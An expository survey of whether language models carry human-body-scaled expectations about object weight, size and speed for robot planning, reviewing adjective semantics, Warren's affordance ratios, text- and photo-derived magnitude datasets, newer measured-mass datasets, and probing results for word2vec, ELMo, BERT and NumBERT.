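# Human-scale priors about object weight, size and speed in language models

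## What it means for a model's expectations to be human-scale

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and in the process it learns a good deal about the physical world, such as that a suitcase weighs more than a spoon, a door is taller than a chair, and a car outruns a bicycle. People wrote nearly all of that text, and they called suitcases heavy and shelves high relative to their own bodies. Engineers now use language models to plan tasks for robots, along with vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text. Robots vary in size and strength far more than adult people do. A small desktop arm may struggle with a full cup, while an industrial arm can move a car door. Whether expectations learned from human writing suit such machines is an empirical question, and testing it requires defining a few terms first.

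A scalar attribute is a property measured on a numerical scale, such as mass, length or speed. A model's learned prior for an attribute is what the model expects from training, before it uses anything stated or shown about the particular case. If someone asks for the mass of "a school bag" without adding detail, the answer comes from the learned prior. This prior is best pictured as a probability distribution over possible masses, with most of the probability around a few kilograms and almost none around a tonne. A supplied measurement is a number in the prompt, such as "this bag weighs 2 kg", and it should override the learned prior.

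Embodiment is the physical form of an agent, including its size, strength, reach, speed and gripper. A model has a human-body default if it tends to judge sizes, weights, speeds or possible actions as if the agent had an ordinary human body. A model can have this default even if its learned prior about the weight of a bag is accurate, because the prior may concern only the bag and not the agent that has to lift it.

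### Why a logarithmic scale

Everyday things differ in size by large factors. *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, a study of what people think they can do with objects, grouped pictures of ordinary things by size. The smallest group averaged 17 cm and the largest 5,317 cm, about 310 times as much. On a linear axis, every group averaging 146 cm or less falls within the first 3% of the length, and a few very large objects take up the rest. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the size by the same factor, those same groups take up more than a third.

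A logarithmic scale also measures errors by ratio rather than by difference. Suppose a model estimates that a 2 kg bag weighs 4 kg and a 1,000 kg car weighs 1,002 kg. Both estimates are 2 kg too high, but the bag's is double the true weight and the car's is only 0.2% too high. The base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true weight is 0.30 for the bag and about 0.001 for the car, which fits the ordinary sense of how wrong each estimate is.

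An estimate can get a good logarithmic score and still lead to a bad decision. Estimating that a 2 kg bag weighs 3.2 kg is off by a factor of only 1.6, which would look respectable in a table of results. But it would imply that a robot that can carry 3 kg can't carry the bag, when in fact it can.

### Three senses of "human-scale"

People can mean three different things when they call a model's expectations human-scale, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

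One sense of "human-scale" concerns coverage, meaning which objects and values people write about. If writers mostly describe groceries, furniture and luggage, a model's training text will include many masses between a few grams and a few hundred kilograms and far fewer outside that range. Its learned prior might then be precise for kettles but poor for bacteria or container ships. We couldn't infer from this gap whose body the model assumes. A model with narrow coverage could still judge correctly that 2 kg is too much for a tiny arm.

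A model's expectations can also be human-scale in the standard it uses for words such as "heavy", "close" and "fast". "Close" may mean within reach of a human arm, and "fast" may mean too quick for a person to react. A model that has every mass and distance right can still misapply these words if it sets the threshold in the wrong place.

The last is action, meaning what a model treats as possible for someone to do with an object. Psychologists use the term "affordance" for an action, such as lifting or sitting, that an object makes possible for a particular agent. Standards and actions usually match, but they can differ. For example, a model might label a bag as heavy for a small robot and then write "pick up the bag" as the first step of that robot's plan.

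### The threshold behind "heavy"

Linguists call words like "heavy" and "tall" gradable adjectives. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, set out the standard account of their truth conditions. A measure function, written μ, returns a thing's value on the scale, and "Gloria is tall" is true exactly when μ_height(Gloria) ≥ t. The threshold t is open and depends on context. "Gloria is taller than 185 cm" has the same form with a fixed number in place of t, so it lacks that openness. For weight the rule reads:

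x is heavy if and only if μ_weight(x) ≥ t

The comparison class, the set of things a speaker compares the object with, helps to settle t. A 2 kg laptop is heavy for a laptop, but a suitcase of the same mass is light for a suitcase. The average of the class can't serve as t, because a gymnast can be taller than the average gymnast and still not be tall for a gymnast. Bylinina repeats this old counterexample in *Functional Standards and the Absolute / Relative Distinction*. Some theorists therefore require a thing to exceed the norm significantly, and others replace the single cut-off with a range. On either view, a model could represent the whole distribution of suitcase masses correctly and still lack a definite value for t.

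Comparing the weights of two things requires no standard for what counts as heavy. *Implementing a Logical Inference System for Japanese Comparatives* (2025) treats "heavy" as a relation between a thing and a degree of weight. "John is heavier than Bob" means that there is some degree that John's weight reaches and Bob's does not. This formula includes no threshold for "heavy" and no reference to who is lifting. A test that only asks which of two objects weighs more therefore cannot show whether a model uses the human body as its default standard, however well or badly the model does.

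A model can also be better at ordering things than at estimating their magnitudes, or the reverse. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) reports that language models order political parties better than they place them on a scale. Even with credit for near misses, placement scored 58.8%, while giving the same answer every time would have scored 80.7%. The paper contrasts this with other researchers' work on numerical attributes, where the order implied by a model's predicted values was more accurate than its direct comparisons. If that holds for mass and length, a model can contain usable values for two objects and fail to use them when asked to compare the objects directly.

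The threshold account also suggests how human standards could get into a learned prior. In Égré and Spector's model of communication, a listener who hears that Gloria is tall is unsure of both her height and the threshold t, and revises both together. If the two are independent beforehand, the probability of a given height after hearing "tall" is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the probability that t is at or below that height. For example, if a box is equally likely to weigh 1, 5 or 20 kg, and the threshold for "heavy" is equally likely to be 5 or 20 kg, hearing "heavy" changes the probabilities of the three weights to 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The inference is only as good as the listener's guess about t. Writers seldom need to specify that they mean heavy for a person, since their readers are people too, so a model trained on their sentences may learn the human threshold without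 any label that marks it as human.

Adding "for this robot" should set the standard of comparison, but the phrase works differently from "for a suitcase". "John is tall for a basketball player" implies that John is a basketball player, whereas in "This pool is a little bit deep for my daughter", one of Bylinina's examples, the phrase names the pool's user. The standard then comes from an implied purpose and is roughly the greatest depth at which the girl can use the pool. Bylinina calls this a functional standard. Her evidence from modifiers such as "slightly" suggests that it is also more precise than the ordinary kind. "Slightly tall for a basketball player" sounds odd, while "slightly deep for a 3-year-old" is fine. Her dissertation, *The Grammar of Standards* (2014), argues more generally that phrases that seem to set a standard in the same way rely on very different linguistic mechanisms.

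"Heavy for this robot" is like the pool example, because it relates the bag's weight to a purpose rather than comparing the bag with other robots. If the purpose is to lift the bag, the natural threshold is the robot's payload, the greatest mass that its maker rates it to carry. This is useful for experiments because "too heavy for this robot to lift" has a right answer, whereas "heavy" on its own has borderline cases that no answer key can settle. A different purpose would change the threshold, because an arm that can lift a load once may be unable to hold it at full stretch all afternoon.

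### How people scale actions to their bodies

The idea that the same object offers different things to different bodies comes from the American psychologist James Gibson. Warren (2021) explains in *Information Is Where You Find It* that Gibson defined affordances as properties of the environment taken with reference to an animal's body and its capacities for action. Warren's own contribution was to express them as ratios of a measurement of the environment to a matching measurement of the animal, so that the units cancel. If the theory is right, behaviour should change at the same ratio in large and small individuals, even though the absolute sizes differ.

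In an early test, Warren showed short and tall people steps of various heights and asked which ones they could climb. According to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, he defined the critical height as the one people judged climbable half of the time. Tall people accepted higher steps, but the difference between the groups disappeared once he divided each critical height by leg length. The limit was 0.88 of leg length, or about 70 cm for an 80 cm leg and about 84 cm for a 95 cm leg. In Warren's biomechanical model, the limit equals total leg length plus upper leg length minus lower leg length.

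Warren and Suzanne Whang then asked large and small adults to walk naturally through openings of different widths, and recorded when they began to turn their shoulders. Large people turned at wider openings, but the two groups' results coincided when plotted against the ratio of opening width to shoulder width, with both groups beginning to turn at 1.3. When people stood back and judged whether they could walk straight through, the boundary was 1.16 for both groups. Warren thinks slightly different instructions may explain the difference between the two ratios. *Visuomotor Control of Human Adaptive Locomotion*, drawing on this and later work, gives a range of 1.1 to 1.3.

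A third experiment tested how people were judging the width of openings. They may have been using their eye height, because the angle from the horizon down to the base of an opening, together with the opening's visual width, gives its size in units of the viewer's eye height. The researchers secretly raised the floor behind a viewing screen, which made openings look wider by that measure, and people accepted narrower ones. Their boundary was nearly the same in units of effective eye height, at 0.29 with the raised floor and 0.28 with the flat one.

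Warren concludes from such results that perceivers pick up the relevant ratio from the light that reaches them, and that psychologists rely far too much on stored knowledge to explain it. Even if he is right about people, a model that works from text alone has no horizon or eye height to use, so it has only its learned prior and whatever the prompt supplies. People can also recalibrate through experience when their bodies change, for instance when a backpack makes them wider, whereas a model given a new robot in a prompt has only a description of it and no chance to practice.

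The critical ratio can differ between kinds of body. Bumblebees start turning sideways to pass through a gap when it is about twice their wingspan, while walking humans start at 1.3 times their shoulder width. Putting a robot's width into the human formula could therefore give the wrong answer if the robot sways less or steers worse than a person.

Size is only part of what makes an expectation human-scale. Gibson held that an object must be comparable in size to an animal to offer it any affordances, and *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* finds a boundary in people's judgements near human body size. But *Perception of Affordance during Short-Term Exposure to Weightlessness in Parabolic Flight* includes weight, energy and action capabilities among the relevant properties of the animal. Strength matters especially for robots, since two arms of the same length can differ greatly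 in how much they can lift.

### One bag and three robots

For lifting, the counterpart of Warren's ratios is the load ratio, which is an object's mass divided by the payload of the robot lifting it. A robot is overloaded when the ratio is above 1. In an invented example, a bag weighs 2 kg, a crate weighs 40 kg, and three robots have payloads of 0.5, 3 and 100 kg.

| Robot's payload | Load ratio of the 2 kg bag | Load ratio of the 40 kg crate |
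|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 4 | 80 |
| 3 kg | 0.67 | 13.3 |
| 100 kg | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The same bag is four times too heavy for the first robot, a substantial but safe load for the second and a negligible one for the third. Suppose a model has both masses right but applies a human lifting limit of 20 kg to every agent. It will judge that all three robots can lift the bag, which is wrong for the weakest, and that none can lift the crate, which is wrong for the strongest. Both errors come from the lifting limit, so better knowledge of mass would not correct them.

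Saying that the weakest robot can lift the bag is a false positive, and saying that the strongest cannot lift the crate is a false negative. A model that defaults to a human body should overestimate robots weaker than a person and underestimate stronger ones. All its errors should involve objects whose mass lies between the robot's payload and the human limit, a range that widens as the robot's payload gets further from that limit.

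A model might also adjust part of the way. Suppose its working threshold is halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the human limit and the robot's payload. For the robot with a 0.5 kg payload, the threshold is about 3.2 kg, so the model still wrongly assigns it the bag. For the robot with a 100 kg payload, it is about 45 kg, so the model gets the crate right. Because partial adjustment removes only one of the two errors, testing a handful of objects could easily give a misleading picture.

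Both halves of the prediction need testing, because a model that simply agrees to every request would also overestimate weak robots, though it would make no mistakes about the crate and the strong robot. It is harder to rule out that the model assumes a typical robot instead of a person, since that would also produce errors in both directions. The two defaults would differ in the payload at which the errors change direction, which would be near 20 kg if the model assumes the invented person above and perhaps near 5 kg if it assumes a common laboratory arm. The choice of objects also matters, because all three robots can lift a 200 g apple, so even a model with a complete human-body default would pass a test that used only apples.

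## Datasets of object size, weight and speed drawn from text and human judgement

Researchers need a reference value to check a model's estimate of a bag's weight, and thousands of such values to test the model on everyday objects in general. Between 2016 and 2019, several groups tried to get these values from web pages, photographs and crowd workers instead of measuring the objects. Their datasets also help explain how language models learn, because the models train on the same kind of text and could be misled by whatever misled the people who built the datasets.

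### Why ordinary facts go unwritten

People seldom write down what everyone knows. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) gave the name "reporting bias" to the gap between how often something happens and how often people mention it. They ran Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims, on a large collection of books, news, blogs and encyclopedia articles. Almost a million of the extracted claims were that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 were that a person may have a spleen. In a sample of about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" was nearly four times as common as "breathed". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in the United States in 2006 a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely as a plane to crash per mile travelled.

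Gordon and Van Durme's explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A writer will mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. People also write more about what they value, so someone reporting on a forest fire will count the houses lost and ignore the chipmunks. And some knowledge is rarely written down because people learn it by moving around in the world, possibly before they can talk. For example, you can't grab something that is out of reach. A robot planner needs this kind of knowledge, and how far the robot can reach depends on the length of its arm.

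Text can convey facts that it doesn't state. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, "she managed to lift the suitcase" suggests that the suitcase was almost too heavy for her to lift. A model could learn a good deal about human strength from such sentences without reading a lifting limit in kilograms.

Reporting bias in language models is better documented for colour than for weight. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) collected colour judgements directly from people, because an earlier study had taken its reference colours from Wikipedia text, which contained the bias it was trying to measure. The colours found in text agreed better with people's judgements for objects that come in several colours than for objects with a single typical one, as one would expect if writers don't mention that a banana is yellow. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues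 (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, then asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, for typical colours, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. This finding may not extend to mass, which requires a number and a unit as well as a word.

### Sizes from search results and photographs

Early attempts to find object sizes on the web used search patterns such as "the size of a car is * unit", where the star stands for any number. They underestimated the size of cars because people state the size of toy cars more often than that of real ones. In *Are Elephants Bigger than Butterflies?*, Bagherinezhad, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2016) combined this kind of search with photographs, in which people record relative sizes without meaning to. For example, the many photographs of cats by windows show that a window is bigger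 than a cat, which hardly anyone writes down.

In each Flickr photograph, the program found the two objects, measured the area of the box around each, and corrected for estimated distance from the camera to get a ratio of their sizes. Few photographs show a sofa and a tree together, so the program built a sparse network, the "size graph", that linked objects often pictured together. It could then compare a sofa with a tree by comparing each with a cat. The network had at least two separate routes between any two objects, so one bad link could not ruin a comparison. It also had some odd features; for example, the estimated size of a chair depended mainly on that of a cat.

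Each object in the network has a distribution of sizes rather than a single size. Earlier work used the normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve, and the paper gives two objections to it using the example of apples with a mean size of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. A normal distribution would give a small but positive probability to negative sizes, which are impossible. It would also make an apple smaller than 0.1, a fiftieth of the average, more likely than one larger than 10, twice the average, because 0.1 is 4.9 standard deviations below the mean, while 10 is 5 standard deviations above it.

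The log-normal distribution avoids both problems by making the logarithm of size follow the bell curve:

log size(i) ~ N(μᵢ, σᵢ²)

Under a log-normal distribution, sizes are always positive, and an apple is as likely to be twice the typical size as half of it. The paper sets μ = ln 5 and σ = 1 for its log-normal apple. This σ is far too large for real fruit, since it would make about a quarter of all apples at least twice the typical size. With σ = 0.2, which gives about the same relative spread as the normal example, roughly one apple in 3,800 would be that big. The argument for the log-normal shape doesn't depend on the value of σ.

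The same model gives the probability that one object is bigger than another:

P(size(i) > size(j)) = 1 − Φ((μⱼ − μᵢ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In an invented example, chairs have a typical size of 0.9 m with σ = 0.2, and dogs have a typical size of 0.6 m with σ = 0.4. The logarithms of the typical sizes differ by 0.41 and the combined spread is 0.45, so the probability that a randomly chosen chair is bigger than a randomly chosen dog is about 0.82. The program chose the values of μ and σ that made all its observations from text and photographs most probable. The measure of size was slightly inconsistent, because the photographs supplied ratios of area while two of the three text patterns were for height or width.

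To test the method, the researchers asked people which of two things was bigger, and let them answer "not obvious". They discarded pairs that people called not obvious, such as a bird and a microscope, and pairs on which people disagreed. They then added every comparison that logically followed from the rest, which gave 486 pairs of 41 objects. The older text method, which used normal distributions, got 63.4% of them right, where guessing would get 50%. Text alone with log-normal distributions got 75.3%, photographs alone 78.4%, and the two together 83.5%. Supplying the true sizes of about ten objects made the results nearly perfect, because the correct values spread through the network to the other objects.

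### Relations implied by verbs

In Verb Physics (2017), Maxwell Forbes and Yejin Choi worked around reporting bias in a different way, by inferring physical relations from verbs. People rarely need to write that a house is bigger than a person, but they often write that someone went into a house, and the verb implies that the house is bigger. The dataset covers size, weight, strength, rigidity and speed. Each label records whether the first object in a pair is typically greater than, less than or roughly equal to the second on one of these dimensions, without giving any amounts.

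The method infers together what a verb implies about the things it connects and how those things compare. Suppose the system starts with the label that a person is heavier than a ball. Many sentences describe people throwing balls, so the system raises its probability that throwers are heavier than what they throw. It then applies this to sentences about people throwing sticks and infers that a person is heavier than a stick. Links between similar verbs, such as "throw" and "toss", and between similar objects extend these inferences to more verbs and objects. Other verb patterns compare two objects rather than a person and an object, as when someone puts a key in a drawer. The system passes revised probabilities along all these links until they settle, so evidence about a verb can correct an estimate about an object, and vice versa.

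Crowd workers labelled 3,656 object pairs, which later researchers used as a test. In *How Large Are Lions?*, Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019) checked 100 of the comparisons and agreed with only 57 of the labels. Some questions had no sensible answer, such as whether a friend is stronger than a bed or whether a seal is bigger than a place. New crowd workers, told to reject such questions, rejected or disagreed on 59.5% of 7,322 comparisons.

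Systems could also score too well on the test through memory, because about 95% of its questions involved an object from the training examples. A system could learn, for instance, that people are usually heavier than whatever they are compared with. The best system at the time, which Yiben Yang and colleagues had built from word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), scored 76% on the original split. When Elazar and colleagues used different objects for training and testing, its score fell to 70% on one part of the data and 71% on the other.

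Verb Physics uses the human body as a reference more directly than the size graph does, because a person is one of the two things compared in many of its sentences. "She threw the ball" is good evidence of how the ball compares with her, and it roughly limits the ball's weight to what a person could throw. But it doesn't show whether a small desktop robot arm could throw it.

### Numbers found near words

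Elazar and colleagues built Distributions over Quantities, a resource of actual quantities collected from billions of English web pages. It covers ten attributes: time of day, price, length, area, volume, mass, temperature, duration, speed and voltage. A program finds a number with a unit, converts it to a standard unit, and attaches it to the nouns, verbs and adjectives nearby. From "The fast car was driving 50 miles per hour", it would record about 22 metres per second for "car", and also for "fast" when "fast" describes a car. After enough sentences, each word has a distribution of values.

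The resource has more than 350,000 entries, each a combination of a term and an attribute that occurred more than 1,000 times. People often describe these entries as words, but "car" with speed and "car" with length are separate entries, so the number of distinct words is smaller. Without the 1,000-occurrence minimum, there are over 122 million entries, most of them rare.

A word's appearance near a number is weak evidence that the number describes it. A sentence about annual peanut production of 828,000 tons adds that mass to the data for "peanut", and one about a train that covers a 466-mile route at 49 mph adds that speed to the data for "route". Cars are assigned a volume of 2 litres, which describes their engines. The program tries to limit such errors by discarding sentences with a negation, and stricter versions accept only words within ten words of the number, or within three. It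 ignores numbers without units, so it collects nothing from "New York was a scorching 110".

Words with several meanings cause a different problem. *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020), which used the resource to train probes, shows that the entry for the length of "runner" has two peaks, one from cloths laid along tables and floors and the other from race distances. The numbers in both peaks may be accurate, but a race distance isn't the length of any runner. A median can fall between two such peaks, at a length that fits neither meaning. "Crane" similarly mixes a bird with a building machine.

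Zhang and colleagues divided the values into 12 logarithmic bands, each roughly an order of magnitude wide. They calculated, for another purpose, that a value drawn at random from an object's distribution falls in that object's most common band only 57% of the time for length and 54% for mass. Some of this spread is real, since dogs, for example, vary a lot in weight, but much of it is probably noise.

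### How accurate the text-derived values are

To compare two objects, Elazar and colleagues compared the medians of their distributions. They tested this on the 486 size pairs, their cleaned version of Verb Physics, and a new set of pairs. Each new pair came from a single category, such as a skunk and a lemur for mass or a tractor and a truck for speed. The table gives the share of correct answers. Its first row shows the results of guessing for the size pairs and of always giving the most common answer for the other two tests.

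| Method | 486 size pairs | Cleaned Verb Physics | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing or commonest answer | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| Size graph | 83.5% | – | – |
| Word embeddings | 85.8% | 87% | 57% |
| Quantities, same sentence | 87.2% | 77% | 62% |
| Quantities, within ten words | 87.7% | 77% | 62% |
| Quantities, within three words | 85.8% | 80% | 61% |

Without any training examples, the method did as well as more elaborate ones on the size pairs. Its score fell to about 62% on the new test, which matters more because a robot in a kitchen has to distinguish a mug from a jug more often than an elephant from a butterfly. The size pairs also make every method look better than it is, because their makers had removed all the comparisons that people found hard.

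The researchers also tested whether the values themselves were plausible. They replaced each object's median with a range covering a factor of ten and asked people whether the range fitted the object. The median speed of a car, for example, was 99.7 km/h, so its range was 10 to 100 km/h. A median of 101 km/h would presumably have given a range of 100 to 1,000 km/h, so a tiny change could turn a pass into a failure. People accepted 79% of the ranges for length, 77% for speed and 61% for mass.

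These scores are modest for such a lenient test. The resource can give the rough size of most things, but a tenfold range is too coarse for many decisions about lifting them.

### Where the human standpoint gets in

Reporting bias is a limited problem for these resources in some respects. The text doesn't have to state that an elephant outweighs a butterfly, because the program can compare the masses reported separately for each. But people give measurements more readily for exceptional cases. For example, the phrase "slowest car" has its own entry with many speeds, some of them high.

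Elazar and colleagues compared the average temperatures of countries in their resource with the true ones and found that nearly all were too high. The highest were Turkey's, at 58.8 °C, and Libya's, at 57.7 °C. The researchers attributed the general pattern to exaggeration. Libya's figure is very close to the 58 °C that a Libyan weather station reported in 1922, which was long famous as a world record. Cooking temperatures in turkey recipes may well have contributed to Turkey's figure.

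The data also reflect the purposes for which people weigh and measure things, mainly trade, transport, cooking and sport. The resource gives the mass of alfalfa in tons because farmers and traders write about harvests, and hardly anyone weighs a single plant. Elazar and colleagues list a sentence about the men's 73 kg class at a judo championship among their sources of correct values, but 73 kg there is a category for grouping competitors by weight. The monthly temperatures follow the seasons of the northern hemisphere, where most English-language web pages come from.

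Human judgements can depend on where the judges live. Annotators in India accepted 58% of the price ranges, while annotators in the United States accepted 76% of the same ranges. All the American annotators thought a suit could cost between $1,000 and $10,000, while the Indian annotators thought it could not. The researchers repeated only the price questions, so it is unknown how much of the low score for mass came from the judges. But a suit weighs about the same in both countries, so annotators should have less reason to disagree about its mass.

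A bodily standard is most likely to enter the data through adjectives. The resource ranked adjectives such as "tiny", "large" and "gigantic" correctly in up to 89% of pairs on one test. It compared two adjectives only through nouns that both describe, so hot coffee is compared with cold coffee and not with a cold star. This controls for the comparison class but not for the speaker. If travellers call 25 kg suitcases heavy, the program will record 25 kg for "heavy suitcase", and the entry will reflect what people find hard to carry.

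For nouns, a mass derived from text can be correct for every robot, because a 2 kg bag weighs 2 kg whether a person, a desktop arm or a forklift picks it up. The selection of objects may still be narrow. Most objects in these resources are animals, vehicles, food, tools and household items, and a dataset of only these could be entirely correct but useless for mining equipment. Giving the mass of alfalfa in tons is a different kind of error, since it is wrong for robots of any size.

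### Newer datasets with measured masses

Several datasets from 2025 and 2026 give the masses of particular objects instead of values found in text. Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQuantAgent*, filmed about 300 everyday objects and weighed most of them on a digital scale accurate to 0.3 g, using manufacturers' figures for objects too large or unsafe to weigh. The masses run from about 1 g to 5 kg, with a median of 80 g. For the lightest objects, an error of 0.3 g is about 30% of the mass. The researchers built the dataset because Amazon Berkeley Objects, which earlier studies of mass estimation had used, consists largely of furniture and has a median mass of 12.7 kg.

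*Australian Supermarket Object Set (ASOS)* (2025) gives masses and dimensions for 50 products available in Australia, including a 126 g tin of tuna and a 1,074 g carton of milk. Dividing an object's mass by a robot's payload gives the load ratio. The carton of milk would overload a robot with a 0.5 kg payload, at a ratio of about 2.1, but its ratio for a 3 kg payload is 0.36.

*Learning to Weigh Waste* (Islam, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of photographs, dimensions and weights for 10,421 pieces of commercial and industrial waste. The weights range from 3.5 to 3,450 kg with a median of 210 kg, so most of the objects are far too heavy for one person to lift. The paper's summary of the measurements gives an average length of 96 metres, which must be a mistake in the unit.

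A model that defaults to the human body should misjudge only objects whose mass is between the human limit and the robot's payload, so a dataset's range of masses determines which errors it can reveal. In the earlier example, a person can lift 20 kg and the weaker robot 0.5 kg. The heavier household objects weighed by Yokomizo and colleagues fall between these limits, but more than half of their collection is light enough for that robot to lift. None of the collection could reveal that a model underestimates the robot that can lift 100 kg, because a person can lift all of it too. The waste data would be better for this, but only the lighter items would be useful, since even the stronger robot can't lift the typical piece.

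Some newer resources use reference works in place of scales. *GenScale* (Li, Whitton and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether image generators draw things at the right relative size, takes its dimensions from product data, manufacturing and sports standards, food references and surveys of human bodies. It leaves out categories whose sizes vary too much, such as dogs, chairs and bags. For products, it uses the human body as a yardstick, from a hand for anything under 30 cm to a whole person for anything over a metre. The designers chose this human scale explicitly, and the dimensions themselves would be just as correct for a robot. The generators tended to draw small things too large and large things too small. This could reflect a bias towards some typical size or a habit of composition, since illustrators also enlarge a spoon to keep it recognisable beside a table.

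Other datasets get their numbers from AI models. The *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set for which a commercial model estimated the physical properties of objects from pictures. The developers checked each estimate against a range taken from material handbooks and product specifications. If an estimate fell outside the range, they had the model estimate again, and they discarded the object if the second estimate also failed. This removes absurd values, but where the range is wide, an estimate can be wrong by a large factor and still pass. Any bias in the commercial model's prior that stays within the range therefore enters the next model's training data.

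Speed has had less attention than mass. *QuantiPhy* (2025) includes questions about how fast things move in particular videos, such as a car whose length is given as 5.67 m, but it does not record how fast cars usually go. The noisy web-text distributions of 2019 are still hard to replace as a source of typical speeds across many kinds of object.

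## Probes and direct questions about physical magnitudes

Researchers can check what a language model has learned about mass and size against reference values such as those in Distributions over Quantities. They can train a small second model, called a probe, to predict an object's mass from the numbers the language model computes internally, or they can ask the language model directly. The two methods can give different results because a model may contain information that it does not use when it answers.

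### How a probe reads an order of magnitude

Zhang and colleagues probed three encoders, which are networks that turn text into lists of numbers. Word2vec gives each word one fixed list, whereas in ELMo and BERT a word's list depends on the sentence around it. To get BERT's list for an object, they put its name into the sentence "The X is heavy" and took the 768 numbers that BERT computes at a special position summarising the sentence. They used this sentence for every object, even light ones such as a feather. Other adjectives gave very similar results, so the experiment doesn't test which objects BERT would classify as heavy.

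The probe turns these 768 numbers into probabilities for 12 bands of mass. For each band, it multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. If h is the list from BERT, and wₖ and bₖ are the weights and constant for band k, then:

scoreₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

pₖ = exp(scoreₖ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

The second line makes the 12 probabilities positive and ensures they add up to 1. During training, a program compares them with the distribution of masses that web pages gave for the object, and adjusts the probe's weights and constants to bring the two closer. BERT is frozen, meaning its own weights do not change, so the prediction can draw only on what is already in BERT's list and on the probe's 9,228 adjustable numbers. The researchers had masses for 76,424 objects and always tested the probe on objects left out of training.

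An object's band is the base-10 logarithm of its mass in grams, rounded to the nearest whole number. For a 2 kg bag the logarithm is 3.3, which puts it in band 3, from about 316 g to 3.16 kg. Knowing the correct band isn't enough to tell whether the weakest robot in the earlier example, with a payload of 0.5 kg, can lift the bag, because the band includes masses both below and above 0.5 kg.

The researchers also trained a simpler regression probe, which predicts the logarithm of the object's median mass instead of 12 probabilities.

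### How much the encoders contained about mass

The table gives the main results for mass, together with a test on comparisons between objects. For every object, the baseline predicts the overall distribution of masses in the training data. NumBERT is a version of BERT that uses a different notation for numbers. The distance score measures how far the predicted distribution is from the one found on the web, so lower is better.

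| Encoder | Correct band, 12-band probe | Distance score, 12-band probe | Correct band, regression probe | Correct comparisons, regression probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15 | 0.076 | 0.15 | – |
| Word2vec | 0.26 | 0.082 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| ELMo | 0.36 | 0.061 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.33 | 0.062 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| NumBERT | 0.32 | 0.057 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

BERT and ELMo more than doubled the baseline's accuracy. For a ceiling, Zhang and colleagues used 0.537, the chance that a random draw from an object's own values falls in its most common band. They call this a loose upper bound, since a probe that knew the most common band could exceed it by naming that band every time, but it roughly indicates how noisy the data are. ELMo got 54% of the way from the baseline to the ceiling, and BERT got 47%. The results for length were similar, with 0.43 for ELMo and 0.42 for BERT against a baseline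 of 0.24.

The regression probes beat the baseline only slightly for mass and not at all for length. The researchers concluded that a probe can't learn enough from medians and needs the full distribution of values. This seems plausible, since a median can badly misrepresent a word with several meanings.

They also trained probes on 519 animals alone, and ELMo's accuracy rose to 0.43. They take this as evidence that a narrow domain helps, because "crane" can only mean a bird when all the objects are animals. But the baseline also rose, from 0.15 to 0.30, so ELMo's advantage shrank from 0.21 to 0.13. Accuracy rose partly because animals vary less in mass than objects in general. The animal probes also had far fewer training examples, so the smaller advantage doesn't show that ELMo encodes less about animals.

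### Why the scores rank the encoders differently

Zhang and colleagues suspected that encoders learn the scale of objects from numbers that appear near the objects' names, so a clearer way of writing numbers should help. In ordinary notation, the digits of 314.1 all look equally important, although the order of magnitude matters most. They therefore trained NumBERT on text with every number rewritten in scientific notation, so that 314.1 became the digits 3141, a marker and the exponent 2. NumBERT learned from the same Wikipedia articles and books as BERT and did about as well on standard language tests, so comparing these two is fairer than comparing BERT and ELMo, which learned from different texts.

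NumBERT had the best earth mover's distance for mass but was slightly less accurate than BERT and ELMo. Accuracy depends only on whether the most probable band is the right one, so a near miss counts the same as a large error. Earth mover's distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the prediction into the true distribution.

Suppose an object's true distribution is 60% in band 3 and 40% in band 4. One probe predicts 60% for band 3 and 40% for band 7. It gets the top band right, but 40% of its probability is three bands too high, so its distance is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Another probe predicts 40% for band 3 and 60% for band 4. It gets the top band wrong, but only 20% of its probability has to move by one band, so its distance is 0.2. NumBERT's scores suggest that it picked the right band slightly less often but put less probability far from the true bands.

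Word2vec showed the reverse pattern. Its accuracy was well above the baseline's, but its distance was slightly worse, so some of its predictions must have been far off.

A prediction that misses by three bands is wrong about mass by a factor of a thousand, so for lifting, the distance score seems more relevant than accuracy. The researchers also prefer it on general statistical grounds. But NumBERT improved on BERT's distance score only slightly, from 0.062 to 0.057, and it had no advantage on a third measure, which compares the probabilities band by band.

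### From magnitudes to comparisons

The researchers used the same probes, without further training, to answer the cleaned Verb Physics questions about which of two objects is greater. NumBERT's regression probe was right on 76% of them, about the same as the 77% from looking up the web-derived quantities directly. A specialised system by Yiben Yang and colleagues reached 87%.

The regression probes, which had been poor at naming bands, were much better at these comparisons than the 12-band probes, whose best result was 0.54. The paper suggests that a detailed distribution may not help with a three-way choice between greater, less and similar. Another part of the reason is probably that the 12-band probe can't separate two objects with the same most probable band, whereas the regression probe still gives them different numbers. A 0.5 kg bag and a 3 kg bag would fall in the same band, although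 one is six times as heavy.

Word2vec also scored higher on comparisons (0.74) than BERT and ELMo, although it was the least accurate of the encoders on mass with the 12-band probe. A comparison can be right even if both estimates are far too high, as long as they are in the right order.

### What a successful probe may have learned

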